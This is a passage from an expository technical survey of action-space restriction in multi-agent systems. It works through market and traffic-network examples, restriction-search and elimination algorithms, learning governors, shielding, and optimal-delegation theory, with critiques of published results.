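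The agents' total payoff is highest at (b, b), where it is 4. But an agent whose opponent plays b earns 3 by switching to c, and the best response to c is also c. The only equilibrium without randomisation is (c, c), where the total is 2.

If the governor forbids c, each agent does better with b than with a, whatever the other does. They move to (b, b), and the total doubles. If it forbids a instead, nothing changes, because (c, c) is still an equilibrium and no other equilibrium appears.

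Forbidding b is worse than doing nothing, although neither agent was using it. (c, c) is still an equilibrium, but now (a, a) is one too. In the original game, an agent at (a, a) could earn 1 by switching to b. With b gone, the only alternative is c, which also earns 0. The value of the worst equilibrium therefore falls from 2 to 0. A governor who watched these agents at (c, c) would never see b in use and might consider it safe to remove.

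### Caps and floors in the two-firm market

In the market from the first section, two identical firms settle at 36 units each and earn 2,592 together. Suppose the governor wants to raise their joint profit and caps each firm's output at 27 units, so that R contains every quantity from 0 to 27. A firm's most profitable quantity is 54 − q/2 when its rival makes q. Since q is now at most 27, that quantity is at least 40.5, and the firm's profit rises with output until it gets there. Each firm therefore does best by making 27 units whatever its rival does. This makes 27 a dominant action, and the firms can reach the equilibrium without predicting each other's choices.

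This raises each firm's profit to 1,458. No restriction can raise their combined profit further, because together they already earn as much as a monopolist. The governor doesn't have to set the cap exactly. Under any cap k of up to 36, both firms produce k and together earn 2k(108 − 2k), which is more than 2,592 for every k between 18 and 36.

A governor who acts for the buyers can require each firm to make at least 54 units. Neither firm wants to make more than that, because its best response to a rival making 54 is to make 27. Total output is then 108, at which the firms earn nothing and the buyers gain 5,832.

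This works only if the governor can force the firms to produce. Suppose a firm may also close, so that R contains 0 and everything from 54 up. A firm whose rival makes 54 earns nothing whether it produces 54 or closes, so it may close. The other firm is then a monopolist, and 54 is the output that maximizes its profit. This outcome is also an equilibrium, with a price of 66 and a consumer surplus of 1,458, compared with 2,592 without any floor. A floor of 50 avoids the problem. Each firm then earns 400 by producing 50 alongside its rival, so neither closes. The price is 20, and consumer surplus is 5,000.

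### A lighter restriction that breaks easily

The cap at 27 forbids three quarters of the range from 0 to 108. To achieve the same profit while forbidding less, Oesterle and Sharon remove only the quantities from 27 up to 54, a quarter of the range, and permit everything from 54 upwards.

The idea is to put the tempting quantities out of reach. A firm whose rival makes 27 would like to make 40.5. That quantity is now forbidden, and the nearest ones on either side are 27 and 54. Profit falls off equally in both directions from 40.5, so the two earn the same:

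27 · (108 − 27 − 27) = 1,458 and 54 · (108 − 54 − 27) = 1,458.

If 27 is permitted, (27, 27) is an equilibrium, but so is (54, 27), because the first firm is indifferent between 54 and 27, and 27 is the second firm's best response to 54. In the second case, the firms earn 1,458 and 729, or 2,187 together. Having no restriction gives 2,592, so this restriction is worse than none by Oesterle and Sharon's own standard. Oesterle's general formula for the equilibria of this game includes (54, 27) at this boundary, although the accompanying text calls (27, 27) unique.

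The published set leaves out 27, which makes the problem worse. If both firms produce slightly less than 27, either can earn more by switching to 54. If one does, the other would earn most by producing exactly 27, which isn't allowed, so it produces as close to 27 as it can. In simulations, Oesterle and Sharon's search program did find restrictions with the full gain of 12.5%, possibly because it removes quantities in small steps and can go slightly past the boundary.

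In theory, a small repair is enough. If the firms may make up to 27 units or at least 55, then 55 earns only 1,430 against a rival's 27, and (27, 27) is the only equilibrium. But the repair leaves little room for error. Suppose the governor believes a unit costs 12 when it really costs 8. A firm whose rival makes 27 units then earns 1,650 from making 55 and only 1,566 from making 27, so it makes 55. The firms end up at (55, 27) with a joint profit of 2,460, less than the roughly 2,788 they would have earned without a governor. Under the plain cap, both would have stayed at 27, for a joint profit of 3,132. The lighter restriction leaves the firms more options, but a governor has to know the market much better to use it safely.

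### When one rule for everyone fails

Every restriction so far has been uniform, meaning that it gives all agents the same permitted actions. In some games no uniform restriction helps.

| | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: b | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Here c is dominant, so both agents choose it and the total is 8. The best total is 9, when one agent plays b and the other plays c. If the governor forbids c, both play b and the total falls to 4. If it forbids b, both still play c and the total stays at 8.

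Pigou's two roads have the same problem. Half the drivers should take the wide road and half the narrow one. But if the governor closes either road, everyone takes the other and needs an hour, just as they do when both roads are open.

A uniform restriction can solve a game whose best outcome requires agents to choose different actions, provided the agents divide themselves correctly among the actions that remain. Oesterle calls these contribution games and argues that uniform restrictions cannot solve them, because a rule for everyone has to permit every action that anyone should take, and so cannot assign different actions to different agents. Braess' network is a counterexample. Its best outcome sends half the drivers north and half south, and banning the link for everyone produces this split. Drivers spread out evenly without instructions because each prefers the emptier of the two remaining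 routes. On Pigou's roads congestion is too weak to do this, since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one.

Even in Braess' network, a uniform restriction may not achieve the highest possible total utility. Oesterle and Sharon describe a version with only two drivers. Forbidding both from taking the link route raises their total utility from 2 to 4. The total could reach 5 if only one of them took the link route, but no uniform restriction produces that outcome.

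### Individual, conditional and randomised restrictions

An individual restriction gives each agent its own set of permitted actions. In the two-action game above, the governor can forbid only agent 1 from playing c. Agent 1 then has to play b, agent 2 still prefers c, and the total reaches 9.

A governor that can restrict each agent separately can in principle produce any outcome by leaving each agent a single action. This gives the governor full control, with the risks described in the first section. The governor must also be able to tell the agents apart, which is difficult on a platform where one user can open several accounts.

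The outcome is unfair to agent 1, which drops from 4 to 3 while agent 2 rises from 4 to 6. The agents are identical, so the governor has no better reason to disadvantage agent 1 than to disadvantage agent 2.

The governor can avoid favouring either agent by tossing a coin to decide which one may not play c. Each agent then expects (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, and both would accept the coin toss in advance, although one of them still ends up with 3.

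The governor must make a single toss for both agents. If it instead restricts each agent independently with probability p, it sometimes restricts both or neither, and the expected total is 8 + 2p − 6p², which peaks at about 8.17 when p = 1/6. With many agents, independent restriction works almost as well as a joint toss, because the share of restricted agents will be close to p. Oesterle's example is a freeway entrance that opens for each arriving car with probability 30%. On Pigou's roads, a governor could admit each car to the narrow road with probability 1/2. About half would use it, and the average trip would take 45 minutes instead of an hour.

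If a lottery decides who takes the fast road, a driver who makes the same trip every day gets a fair share of fast trips over a year. A lottery is harder to justify when the decision comes only once, as with a licence to open a factory. It also ignores need, so an ambulance is as likely as a tourist to be sent down the slow road.

A conditional restriction applies one rule to everyone but makes the permitted actions depend on an agent's situation. On Pigou's roads, cars with even number plates could use the narrow road on even dates, and cars with odd plates on odd dates. This achieves the same average as the lottery, and drivers know in advance which days they can use the narrow road.

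Oesterle suggests a different condition, under which drivers may enter a freeway only if they will stay on it for more than 20 miles. Oesterle argues that such rules treat everyone equally in expectation because they do not refer to particular agents. This is true of the number plate rule, since every driver's turn comes equally often, but not of the distance rule, because someone who lives five miles from work would never be allowed to take the freeway there.

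Even a uniform restriction can single out one agent in practice. In the earlier market, firm 2 has an older factory with a unit cost of 48. If the governor requires every firm to make either nothing or at least 37 units, firm 1 makes at least 37 whenever it produces, and firm 2 would then lose money by making 37 too. Firm 2 closes, firm 1 makes 54, and joint profit rises from 2,448 to 2,916. The rule applies to every firm, but it has the same effect as an order to shut firm 2's factory. Oesterle distinguishes fairness of treatment, where all agents face the same rule, from fairness of outcome, where they fare equally well under it. The minimum size is fair only in the first sense.

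A governor can also ration a resource without forbidding anyone in particular to use it. Oesterle simulates a district with two car parks, one slightly closer to most destinations. When all ten spaces in the closer car park are open, too many drivers head for it and block the road to it. When none are open, everyone has to use the other car park. Drivers do best on average when six of the ten spaces are open. The governor doesn't have to pick who must park elsewhere, by name or by lot, but the better spaces go to whoever arrives first.

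### Restrictions that respond to the situation

The link in Braess' network should be open in light traffic and closed at rush hour, so a governor may want restrictions that change over time. Oesterle's general model for this is the action-space restricted multi-agent system (ARMAS). It adds the governor's objective u, which here scores states, and a restriction function ρᵢ for each agent to the loop of states, observations and actions from the first section. In state s, agent i may choose only from ρᵢ(s), a subset of its full action set Aᵢ.

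Each step then runs as follows:

1. The governor observes the state s and computes the permitted set ρᵢ(s) for every agent.
2. Each agent receives its observation together with its permitted set, and chooses an action from that set.
3. The joint action and the state determine the next state and the rewards.

An agent's policy depends on its observation and its permitted set, and must assign zero probability to every forbidden action. If there is only one state and all agents share the same permitted set, the model reduces to the restricted game. A uniform ARMAS uses the same function ρ for all agents. A conditional ARMAS also uses one function for all agents, but that function takes the agent's observation as a second input, so agents with different observations can receive different permitted sets.

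The model assumes that violations are impossible, so the software has to prevent them. Oesterle describes two ways to do this. With masking, the platform tells an agent which actions are allowed before it chooses. With replacement, the agent chooses freely, and the platform exchanges a forbidden action for a permitted one. The outcome then depends on which substitute the platform picks. Suppose that two firms don't know about the cap of 27 and each keep ordering 36 units. If the platform substitutes the nearest permitted quantity, each firm makes 27 units and earns 1,458, the same as if it had known the rule. If the platform picks a permitted quantity at random, each firm makes 13.5 units on average, and their expected joint profit falls to about 2,066, well below what they earned together without a governor.

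## How a governor finds a restriction

The restrictions in the examples so far came from solving small games by hand. For a larger system, a governor needs a procedure for choosing which actions to forbid, and procedures differ in how much the governor has to know. Exhaustive search calculates how the agents would respond to each candidate restriction, so it requires their utility functions. Elimination uses a record of the agents' past actions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, needs only a score for each outcome.

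### Why the search is hard

Ten actions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and every subset except the empty one is a possible uniform restriction. Thirty actions give more than a billion. A governor who can restrict agents separately has about 10³⁰ options for ten agents with ten actions each. If the restriction may also depend on the state, each additional state multiplies the number of options.

Such numbers matter more because a slight change to a restriction can completely change its effect, so a search can't start anywhere and rely on small improvements. In the two-firm market, suppose the governor forbids all quantities between 30 and some upper limit but permits both endpoints.

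| Forbidden quantities | Outputs in equilibrium | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 and 36 | 2,592 |
| Between 30 and 38 | 38 and 38 | 2,432 |
| Between 30 and 40 | 40 and 30 | 2,660 |
| Between 30 and 47 | 47 and 30 | 2,387 |
| Between 30 and 49 | 30 and 30 | 2,880 |

Raising the limit from 47 to 49 increases joint profit by about a fifth. A firm whose rival makes 30 units would like to make 39. When the limit is 47, the nearest permitted quantity is 47, so one firm makes that many. Raising the limit to 49 makes 30 the nearest, so both firms make 30. A governor who widened the ban gradually until profit fell would stop almost immediately. Oesterle points out that jumps like these rule out common optimisation techniques such as gradient descent, which follows the slope of a function towards better values.

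*Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2002) proves limits on how well any fast algorithm can choose which roads to close so that drivers who pick their own routes have the shortest trips. In a network with n junctions, one start and one destination, where travel times can rise with traffic in any way, no fast algorithm can guarantee trips less than n/2 (rounded down) times as long as those under the best closures, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

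For travel times of the form ax + b, the corresponding limit is 4/3. Closing roads on these networks never shortens trips by more than that factor, so a governor can achieve the ratio by leaving every road open. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

The potential gains are nevertheless large. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, describes networks of n junctions in which closing n/2 − 1 roads divides travel time by n/2. In such a network with 100 junctions, closing 49 roads would cut every trip to a fiftieth of its travel time. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably detect whether closing roads would reduce travel time in a given network. These results concern worst-case networks, so a method that fails on some of them may still work well on a particular city's roads.

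### Cutting away the worst equilibrium

A restriction can raise the worst-equilibrium value only if it removes an action from each of the current worst equilibria. Oesterle and Sharon built a search algorithm on this fact and named it SOAR, for Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor. Oesterle's thesis calls it AROGU. The algorithm keeps a list of restrictions to examine, which at first contains only the full range of actions, and works as follows:

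1. Take the next restriction from the list and calculate the worst equilibrium under it.
2. For each action that an agent uses in this equilibrium, make a new restriction by also forbidding a small interval around that action, from ε below it to ε above it.
3. Add each new restriction to the list, unless it permits nothing or has been on the list before.
4. Repeat until the list is empty, then choose the restriction with the highest worst-equilibrium value.

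In the market with ε = 1, the first equilibrium is (36, 36), so the algorithm forbids the quantities from 35 to 37. The firms then settle at about 35 and 37, and their joint profit doesn't change. Next, the algorithm tries forbidding 34 to 37 and, separately, 35 to 38. It continues to widen the band on one side or the other and keeps every version, including those that lower profit, so it can continue searching past the drops in the table above.

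Oesterle and Sharon prove that the search finds the best restriction under certain assumptions. Suppose the search is examining a restriction R, and the best one, R*, forbids more. By the same fact, R* must forbid at least one action in R's worst equilibrium. One of the new restrictions removes this action, so the search can still reach R*. The proof requires ε to be small enough that a cut never removes anything R* permits. In practice, a cut of fixed size usually overshoots the ideal boundary slightly, but changing ε by a factor of five changed the results by less than 1%.

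The other assumptions are more demanding. The governor must know every agent's utility function and be able to calculate the worst equilibrium from them. Each action has to be a single number within a bounded range, so the method doesn't cover firms that choose both a price and a quality. Every restricted game must also have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and the rock-paper-scissors example in the previous section has none. In the two-firm market, a governor who knew both firms' utility functions could find the cap of 27 with a few lines of algebra. The search is more useful for games whose equations are known but too complicated to solve by hand.

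The running time has a theoretical limit. The centres of any two cuts on the same branch of the search are at least ε apart, so a branch can contain at most L/ε cuts, rounded up, over a range of length L, or 100 cuts when L = 10 and ε = 0.1. An equilibrium between two firms can involve two different quantities, so each restriction can lead to two new ones, and the limit on the number of restrictions is around 2¹⁰⁰. But the program needed only 912 equilibrium calculations for a market of this size. In this game the forbidden quantities always form one band, and the search varies only the positions of its two edges, so the work grows roughly with the square of the range.

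Oesterle and Sharon ran the search on 191 versions of the market, in which the difference between the highest possible price and the unit cost ranged from 10 to 200 (it is 108 in the example). The restrictions it found consistently raised joint profit by about 12.5%, the most that any restriction can achieve, and forbade about 25% of the quantities.

In the example, this is the band from 27 to 54, which easily fails if the governor is slightly wrong about costs. A plain cap at 27 would be sturdier, but the search never tries it. The search forbids only quantities that a firm produces in the current worst equilibrium, so once both firms produce 27, it does not go on to forbid quantities above 54. To guard against errors, a governor would have to score restrictions under several possible costs and add caps to the list of candidates.

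The second test was a version of Braess' network with two agents, each of which decides what share of its traffic to send over the link. The results again came close to the theoretical optimum, which is at most about 6% better than the ungoverned outcome. Where the percentage gain is largest, the best restriction forbids almost every share except zero, so the governor in effect makes the agents' decision for them.

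### Forbidding actions on the record of past behaviour

A governor that doesn't know the agents' goals can still record what they do. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, proposed using this record to predict the agents' next actions and forbid those most likely to cause trouble. The governor has to know how each joint action would change the environment and how bad the result would be, but not why the agents act as they do.

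At each step, the governor goes through the following calculation:

1. For each agent, count how often it has chosen each action in the current state, and treat the shares as probabilities. If an agent switched on the heating on one of its two earlier visits to this state, that action gets 50%. If the state is new, all actions get equal probabilities.
2. Multiply the agents' probabilities to get the probability of each joint action. This assumes that agents choose independently of one another within a step.
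3. Multiply each of these probabilities by the cost of the state that the joint action leads to, and add up the results. The sum is the expected cost.
4. If the expected cost is above a threshold α, work out how much of it comes from joint actions that include each individual action, and forbid the action with the largest amount. Repeat until the remaining cost is at most α.

The governor can never forbid doing nothing, so every agent always has at least one option.

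Pernpeintner tested the method on a simulated smart home with seven binary variables, which give 128 possible states. At each step, an agent may toggle the window, blinds, heating, lights or alarm, or do nothing. The governor's goal is to keep the heating off whenever the window is open. A quarter of all states violate this goal, and without a governor the home was in one of them about 25% of the time.

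Oesterle reports results for two, three and five agents, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. The governor substantially reduced violations in every case. Both the violation rate and the share of forbidden actions fell over time, which suggests that the governor got better at predicting the agents and could use fewer bans. The benefit was smaller with more agents. Oesterle suspects this is because the probability is spread over more joint actions, so few stand out as dangerous.

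The simulated agents followed fixed rules drawn at random, so the test shows that the method works even when the agents' behaviour reflects no consistent preferences. But because the rules were fixed, no agent tried to get around the governor, and past behaviour is a good guide only while agents keep behaving the same way.

Even with predictable agents, the method has practical limits. The governor has to consider every joint action, and with six actions per agent, five agents have 7,776 joint actions and ten have about 60 million. The governor also can't force an agent to act, so if the window is open, the heating is on and every agent does nothing, the violation continues.

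### Whether elimination forbids more than it needs to

Pernpeintner states a theorem, without proof, that this procedure leaves the agents as much freedom as the threshold allows. According to the theorem, restoring any forbidden action would push the expected cost back above α. Oesterle's thesis supplies a proof, arguing that the governor always forbids the costliest action first, so any action it forbade earlier was at least as costly as the last one. Without the last ban, the cost would have stayed above α, so restoring an earlier action instead would also push it above α.

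This argument compares costs from different stages of the procedure, but an action's cost depends on what the other agents can still do, and later bans can reduce it to zero. A small example shows that the theorem is false.

Agent 1 controls four heaters and agent 2 controls two windows. All the heaters are off and both windows are closed. Agent 1 turns on the main heater with a probability of 40% or one of three small heaters with a probability of 10% each, and otherwise does nothing. Agent 2 opens either the front or the back window, each with a probability of 40%, and otherwise does nothing. A heater running while a window is open is a violation with a cost of 1, and α is 5%.

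| Stage | Expected cost | Costliest action |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | 70% × 80% = 56% | Main heater (32%) |
| Main heater forbidden | 30% × 80% = 24% | Either window (12% each) |
| Front window also forbidden | 30% × 40% = 12% | Back window (12%) |
| Back window also forbidden | 0% | None |

At the end, agent 2 can't open either window, so the main heater can do no harm. Agent 1 is still banned from using it, because the procedure never reconsiders a ban within a step.

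To repair this, the governor makes a final pass once the cost is low enough. It goes through the forbidden actions one at a time and restores each one that doesn't push the cost back above α. In the example, the main heater becomes available again and the windows stay shut. One pass is enough, because restoring one action never lowers the cost of restoring another.

The probability of a violation can also exceed the threshold α, which Oesterle describes as its upper bound, because the procedure doesn't adjust the remaining probabilities after a ban. Suppose the heating is on and a single agent has a 90% chance of opening the front window, a 5% chance of opening the back window and a 5% chance of doing nothing. With α at 5%, the governor forbids the front window and stops, because the back window contributes only 5%. But Oesterle assumes that a ban doesn't change the relative probabilities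 of the other actions, so the agent is now equally likely to open the back window or do nothing, and the probability of a violation is 50%.

To fix this, the governor can rescale the remaining probabilities after each ban so they add up to 100%. It then has to repeat the final pass until nothing changes, because restoring a harmless action now makes the harmful ones less likely.

### Learning restrictions by trial and error

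In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Oesterle and colleagues applied this to the governor. Its action is to give each agent a set of permitted actions, and its reward is the system objective. The agents are treated as part of the environment. If a set of permissions tends to produce a high score in some state, the governor becomes more likely to issue it again in that state. The governor needs no utility functions and no model of how the environment works.

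The researchers tested the idea on a game they call the dining diplomats' problem. The agents sit in a circle, and each can see only its own card and those of its two neighbours. At every step each agent plays one card, and the goal is for all of them to play the same card. The researchers compared ungoverned, fully controlled and governed systems. They ran each system ten times at each of four sizes, with five million steps per run, and both the governors and the agents learned during the runs.

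| Size | No governor | Fully controlled | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 3 cards | Good but imperfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 agents, 5 cards | Some success | Good | About as good as full control |
| 15 agents, 7 cards | No success | About half as good as governed | Best of the three |
| 20 agents, 10 cards | No success | No success | All cards matched in more than 15–20% of steps in four of ten runs |

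In the largest game, the successful governors forbade about half of the cards at any time. Results varied widely between runs, and six of the ten runs did not reach that level.

The governed and fully controlled systems rewarded agents differently, which is unrelated to how much control the governor had. Agents in the fully controlled system received the same reward as the governor, which was 1 if all the cards on the table matched and 0 otherwise. Agents in the governed system received 1 whenever their own card matched those of their two neighbours, so they could tell when they were making progress. The fully controlled governor could also permit several cards, and did so in the larger games. The two governors forbade roughly the same share of cards. The experiment therefore shows the value of giving agents more informative feedback, but provides little evidence about whether a governor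 should leave them more choice.

The comparison between the governed and ungoverned systems is fairer, because the agents in both received the same reward. Adding a governor clearly helped.

The all-or-nothing reward also explains why larger games were difficult. If five agents choose at random from three cards, they all match once in 81 attempts, so a learning program soon receives a reward. With ten agents and five cards, they all match about once in two million attempts. With 20 agents and ten cards, the probability is 10⁻¹⁹, and five million steps will almost certainly pass without a reward. Agents that learn to match their neighbours make a full match much more likely, which gives the governor rewards to learn from.

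This game has a trivial solution at every size. If the governor permits only the first card, everyone matches at every step. The learning governor failed to find this solution in the larger games because it started with no knowledge of the rules and rarely received a reward.

The game also contains almost no conflict. When all the cards match, the agents and the governor all get the highest possible reward. Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives were strongly correlated and leave real conflicts to future work. In the two-firm market, by contrast, each firm would earn more by exceeding the cap of 27. The dining diplomats have no comparable reason to work against their governor, so the results don't show how a learning governor would cope with agents who do.

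The researchers also tried to make the governor use fewer bans by penalizing it in proportion to the share of actions it forbade. The governor dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training and then had to develop new ones. In many runs it never earned any reward from the cards, even in small games. The penalty discourages the governor from trying the restrictions it needs to learn about, although it is a natural way to express a preference for freedom.

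Outside a simulation, a governor would have difficulty collecting enough experience. Oesterle notes that the real effect of a new rule appears only after the agents have settled into new habits. If a city's traffic takes a month to settle after a road closure, the governor learns from only 12 trials a year, and drivers have to live with the bad ones. A learned policy may also change abruptly and be hard to explain to those it governs. As one remedy, Oesterle suggests having language models write restrictions as text, which people could at least read.

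### Software for learning governors

Most software for training several learning agents does not support a governor. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* presents an extension that adds one to PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent environments. In DRAMA, the governor is another agent whose actions are restrictions, so existing learning algorithms can train it like any other.

Such libraries usually handle masking with a list that marks each action as permitted or forbidden. Such a list is impossible when actions form a continuous range and impractical when there are very many, as in a program Oesterle mentions for the video game Dota 2, which had 1,837,080 actions. DRAMA can also describe the permitted actions as a short set or a collection of intervals, such as all quantities up to 27.

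In Oesterle's demonstration with the two-firm market, the governor knows the general form of the market but not its parameters. It watches the firms until their outputs settle, estimates the highest possible price and the unit cost, and uses these to calculate the best restriction. Joint profit rises sharply as soon as the restriction takes effect. This method can supply the information that exhaustive search needs, but only if the market has the assumed form and the firms don't change their output to mislead the governor.

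In another demonstration, a governor learns which roads to close in a small version of Braess' network with four junctions and five roads. It observes the current travel times and receives a higher reward when the average trip is shorter. Drivers always take the currently fastest route. With all roads open, the average trip takes about 17 time steps. During 500,000 training steps, the governor learns to close the link between the two middle junctions. Drivers then split about evenly between the remaining routes, and the average falls to about 15, the best possible value for this network.

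This shows that the software works and that a governor can discover the paradox without being told. But five roads allow 32 patterns of closures, and only 15 of those leave a route open. A governor could have tried all 15 and picked the best in far fewer than 500,000 steps. Learning would be more useful in a network with too many patterns to test, or where the best closure changes with traffic.

### Shields for several learning agents

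Much of the recent work on forbidding actions aims at safety, and its main tool is the shield. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a shield prevents an agent from taking unsafe actions during learning and after deployment. Engineers typically compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment and a description of the states to avoid. In the smart home, a shield would forbid opening the window whenever the heating is on, however rarely anyone had tried it. Under elimination, the governor would forbid this only once a violation seemed likely enough from the record.

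A single shield for the whole system takes much more computation as the number of agents grows, because it has to cover every combination of their situations. Researchers have tried to divide the work in several ways. Some give the agents an order of priority for resolving a danger. Others assign a shield to a part of the environment, which agents join or leave as they cross its border, so that the number of agents doesn't matter. Others merge the shields of agents that come close to each other.

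*Compositional Shielding* uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield guarantees one property as long as the other agents meet their own guarantees. For example, a car's shield can guarantee a safe distance from the car in front, provided that car never brakes harder than an agreed limit. If every car has such a shield, all the guarantees hold together and nobody has to compute a shield for the whole road. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work.

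These methods solve a different problem from the governor's in the two-firm market. The designer has already decided which states are unacceptable, and the shield has to keep the system out of them whatever the agents' goals are. No combination of outputs in the market is unsafe in this sense. The governor has to predict how the firms will respond so that it can move them from one acceptable outcome to a better one.

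*Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) comes closer to this problem by using shields to influence which equilibrium self-interested learners reach. Its shields are probabilistic, so they make an agent more likely to follow a logical rule instead of forbidding everything else. In one experiment, two agents play a public goods game in which each can keep its money or put it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a number f and divides it equally. An agent who contributes one unit gets back f/2, so it profits from contributing only if f is above 2, but the two agents together gain from contributions whenever f is above 1.

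In the experiment, f varies randomly from round to round. Agents without a shield learned to react to its current value, keeping their money when f was below 1 and contributing when it was above 2. The shield instead estimates the average of f and directs the agents towards the equilibrium for that average. This can stop agents from reacting to a single bad round, but it doesn't remove a social dilemma. If f averages 1.5, the equilibrium is for both agents to keep their money, although each would end up with 50% more if both contributed.

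## How much choice to leave better-informed agents

Even a governor that could fully control its agents often does better by leaving them some choice, because they know things it does not. Suppose the two firms in the market have the same unit cost, which is equally likely to be 12 or 60. The governor wants the highest joint profit, but only the firms know which cost they have.

| | Joint profit if cost is 12 | Joint profit if cost is 60 | Average |
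|---|---|---|---|
| No governor | 2,592 | 800 | 1,696 |
| Each firm must make 21 units | 2,772 | 756 | 1,764 |
| Each firm may make up to 27 units | 2,916 | 800 | 1,858 |
| Governor knows the cost and gives orders | 2,916 | 900 | 1,908 |

A governor with full control that doesn't know the cost does best by ordering 21 units, which is too few if the cost is 12 and too many if it is 60. The cap does better because it stops overproduction when the cost is 12 and lets the firms cut their output to 20 units when the cost is 60.

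Agents can also find options that the governor doesn't know about. In the model of *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), an agent searches for solutions and proposes one, which the governor can only accept or refuse. Suppose the agent finds ten options whose values to the governor are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent's preferences are unrelated to those values. A governor that accepts any proposal gets 0.5 on average. If it refuses everything below 0.7, the agent proposes its favourite among the options that pass, and the governor's average rises to about 0.83, counting a search in which no option passes as zero. The governor would average 0.91 if it examined all ten options itself and chose the best.

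Autonomy may also matter for its own sake, especially when the agents are people. Oesterle assumes that less intervention is better, all else being equal, and suggests that a governor choose the mildest of the interventions that achieve its objective equally well. This rule only breaks ties, so a governor that would sacrifice some of its objective to give agents more freedom also needs a way to measure that freedom.

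### Putting a price on restriction

The simplest measure is the degree of restriction, the share of an agent's actions that the governor forbids. Oesterle averages this share when there are several agents. Only actions that are physically possible at the moment should count, since banning an impossible action doesn't reduce the agent's choice.

The measure gives every action the same weight, which can be misleading. In the market with a cost of 12, no firm gains by making more than 54 units, so a cap of 54 forbids half of the range from 0 to 108 but doesn't change what firms do. A ban on quantities between 35 and 37 forbids only about 2% of the range, yet it stops both firms from making the quantity they want. A better measure could be the share of the agents' usual choices that a ban would block, based on a record of past choices like the one in Pernpeintner's method.

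With any such measure d, the governor can maximise u − ω·d, where the weight ω is how much of its objective it would give up for a given amount of freedom. Oesterle argues that no weight is right for every system. As the card-matching game showed, a governor that learns under such a penalty may stop trying restrictions before it finds useful ones. It can avoid this by first searching for effective restrictions and applying the weight only when choosing among them.

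### Optimal delegation

Economists have a theory of how much choice a governor, whom they call the principal, should leave an agent who knows more but wants something different. The theory goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it in 1991.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a treasury that sets the budget of a spending agency. The agency knows how well it can carry out its programme, and it wants more money than the treasury would like to give. In the standard model, the right budget θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent (here, the agency) knows θ, and the governor (the treasury) does not. If the budget is a, the governor's loss is (a − θ)² and the agent's is (a − θ − b)², so the agent always wants b more than the right budget. The governor cannot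 pay the agent and can only choose a set of permitted budgets, from which the agent picks.

An agent with complete freedom picks θ + b, so the governor's loss is b². If the governor ignores the agent and fixes the budget at 1/2, its expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the governor sets a cap c. The agent picks θ + b when θ is below c − b, and picks c otherwise. The expected loss is

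L(c) = (c − b) · b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3,

where the second term is the integral of (c − θ)² from c − b to 1. The derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Putting this back into the formula gives

L = b² − 4b³/3.

When an agent hits the cap c, the governor learns only that θ lies between c − b and 1. The cap should equal the best single budget for all those cases, which is their average, (c − b + 1)/2. This gives c = 1 − b.

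With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8. The agent gets its preferred budget whenever θ is below 0.6, and a budget of 0.8 in the remaining 40% of cases. The expected loss is about 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full freedom and 0.083 with a fixed budget.

| Bias b | Best cap | How often the agent hits it | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
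| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The closer the agent's goal is to the governor's, the more freedom the agent should have. When b is 1/2 or more, the governor should fix the budget. At b = 0.3, full freedom is already worse than a fixed budget, but the cap is better than either. A governor who compared only full freedom and a fixed budget would therefore choose the fixed budget and make no use of what the agent knows.

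Knowledge can also make up for a difference in goals. An unbiased agent that can tell only whether θ is above or below 1/2 leaves the governor with a loss of about 0.021, more than twice the loss from a fully informed agent with a bias of 0.1. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related point about AI systems. A principal should delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are nearly identical to its own, but for a particular range of problems, a capable agent with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but less capable one.

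No other permitted set does better than the cap in this model. As Jain and Roy explain, the agent is already biased upwards, so the governor can gain only by pushing its choice down when θ is high, and a single cap does this best. A floor would push the choice further up. A gap of width w in the middle of the permitted range pushes the choice up as often as down, so the average error stays the same, but the expected loss rises by w²/12 in the cases that the gap affects.

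### Delegating versus asking for advice

The governor could instead ask the agent for θ and set the budget itself. This gives the agent a reason to exaggerate and the governor a reason to discount the report. By Jain and Roy's formulas, an agent with a bias of 0.2 can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.1. The governor's expected loss is then about 0.061, which is worse than if it let the agent choose the budget freely. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the agent's reports contain no information.

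Delegation does better than asking for advice only if the governor commits to leaving the agent's choices alone. An agent that picks a budget of 0.5 reveals that θ is 0.3, and the governor will then want to cut the budget to 0.3. Agents that expect such cuts will ask for more, which makes their choices as unreliable as advice.

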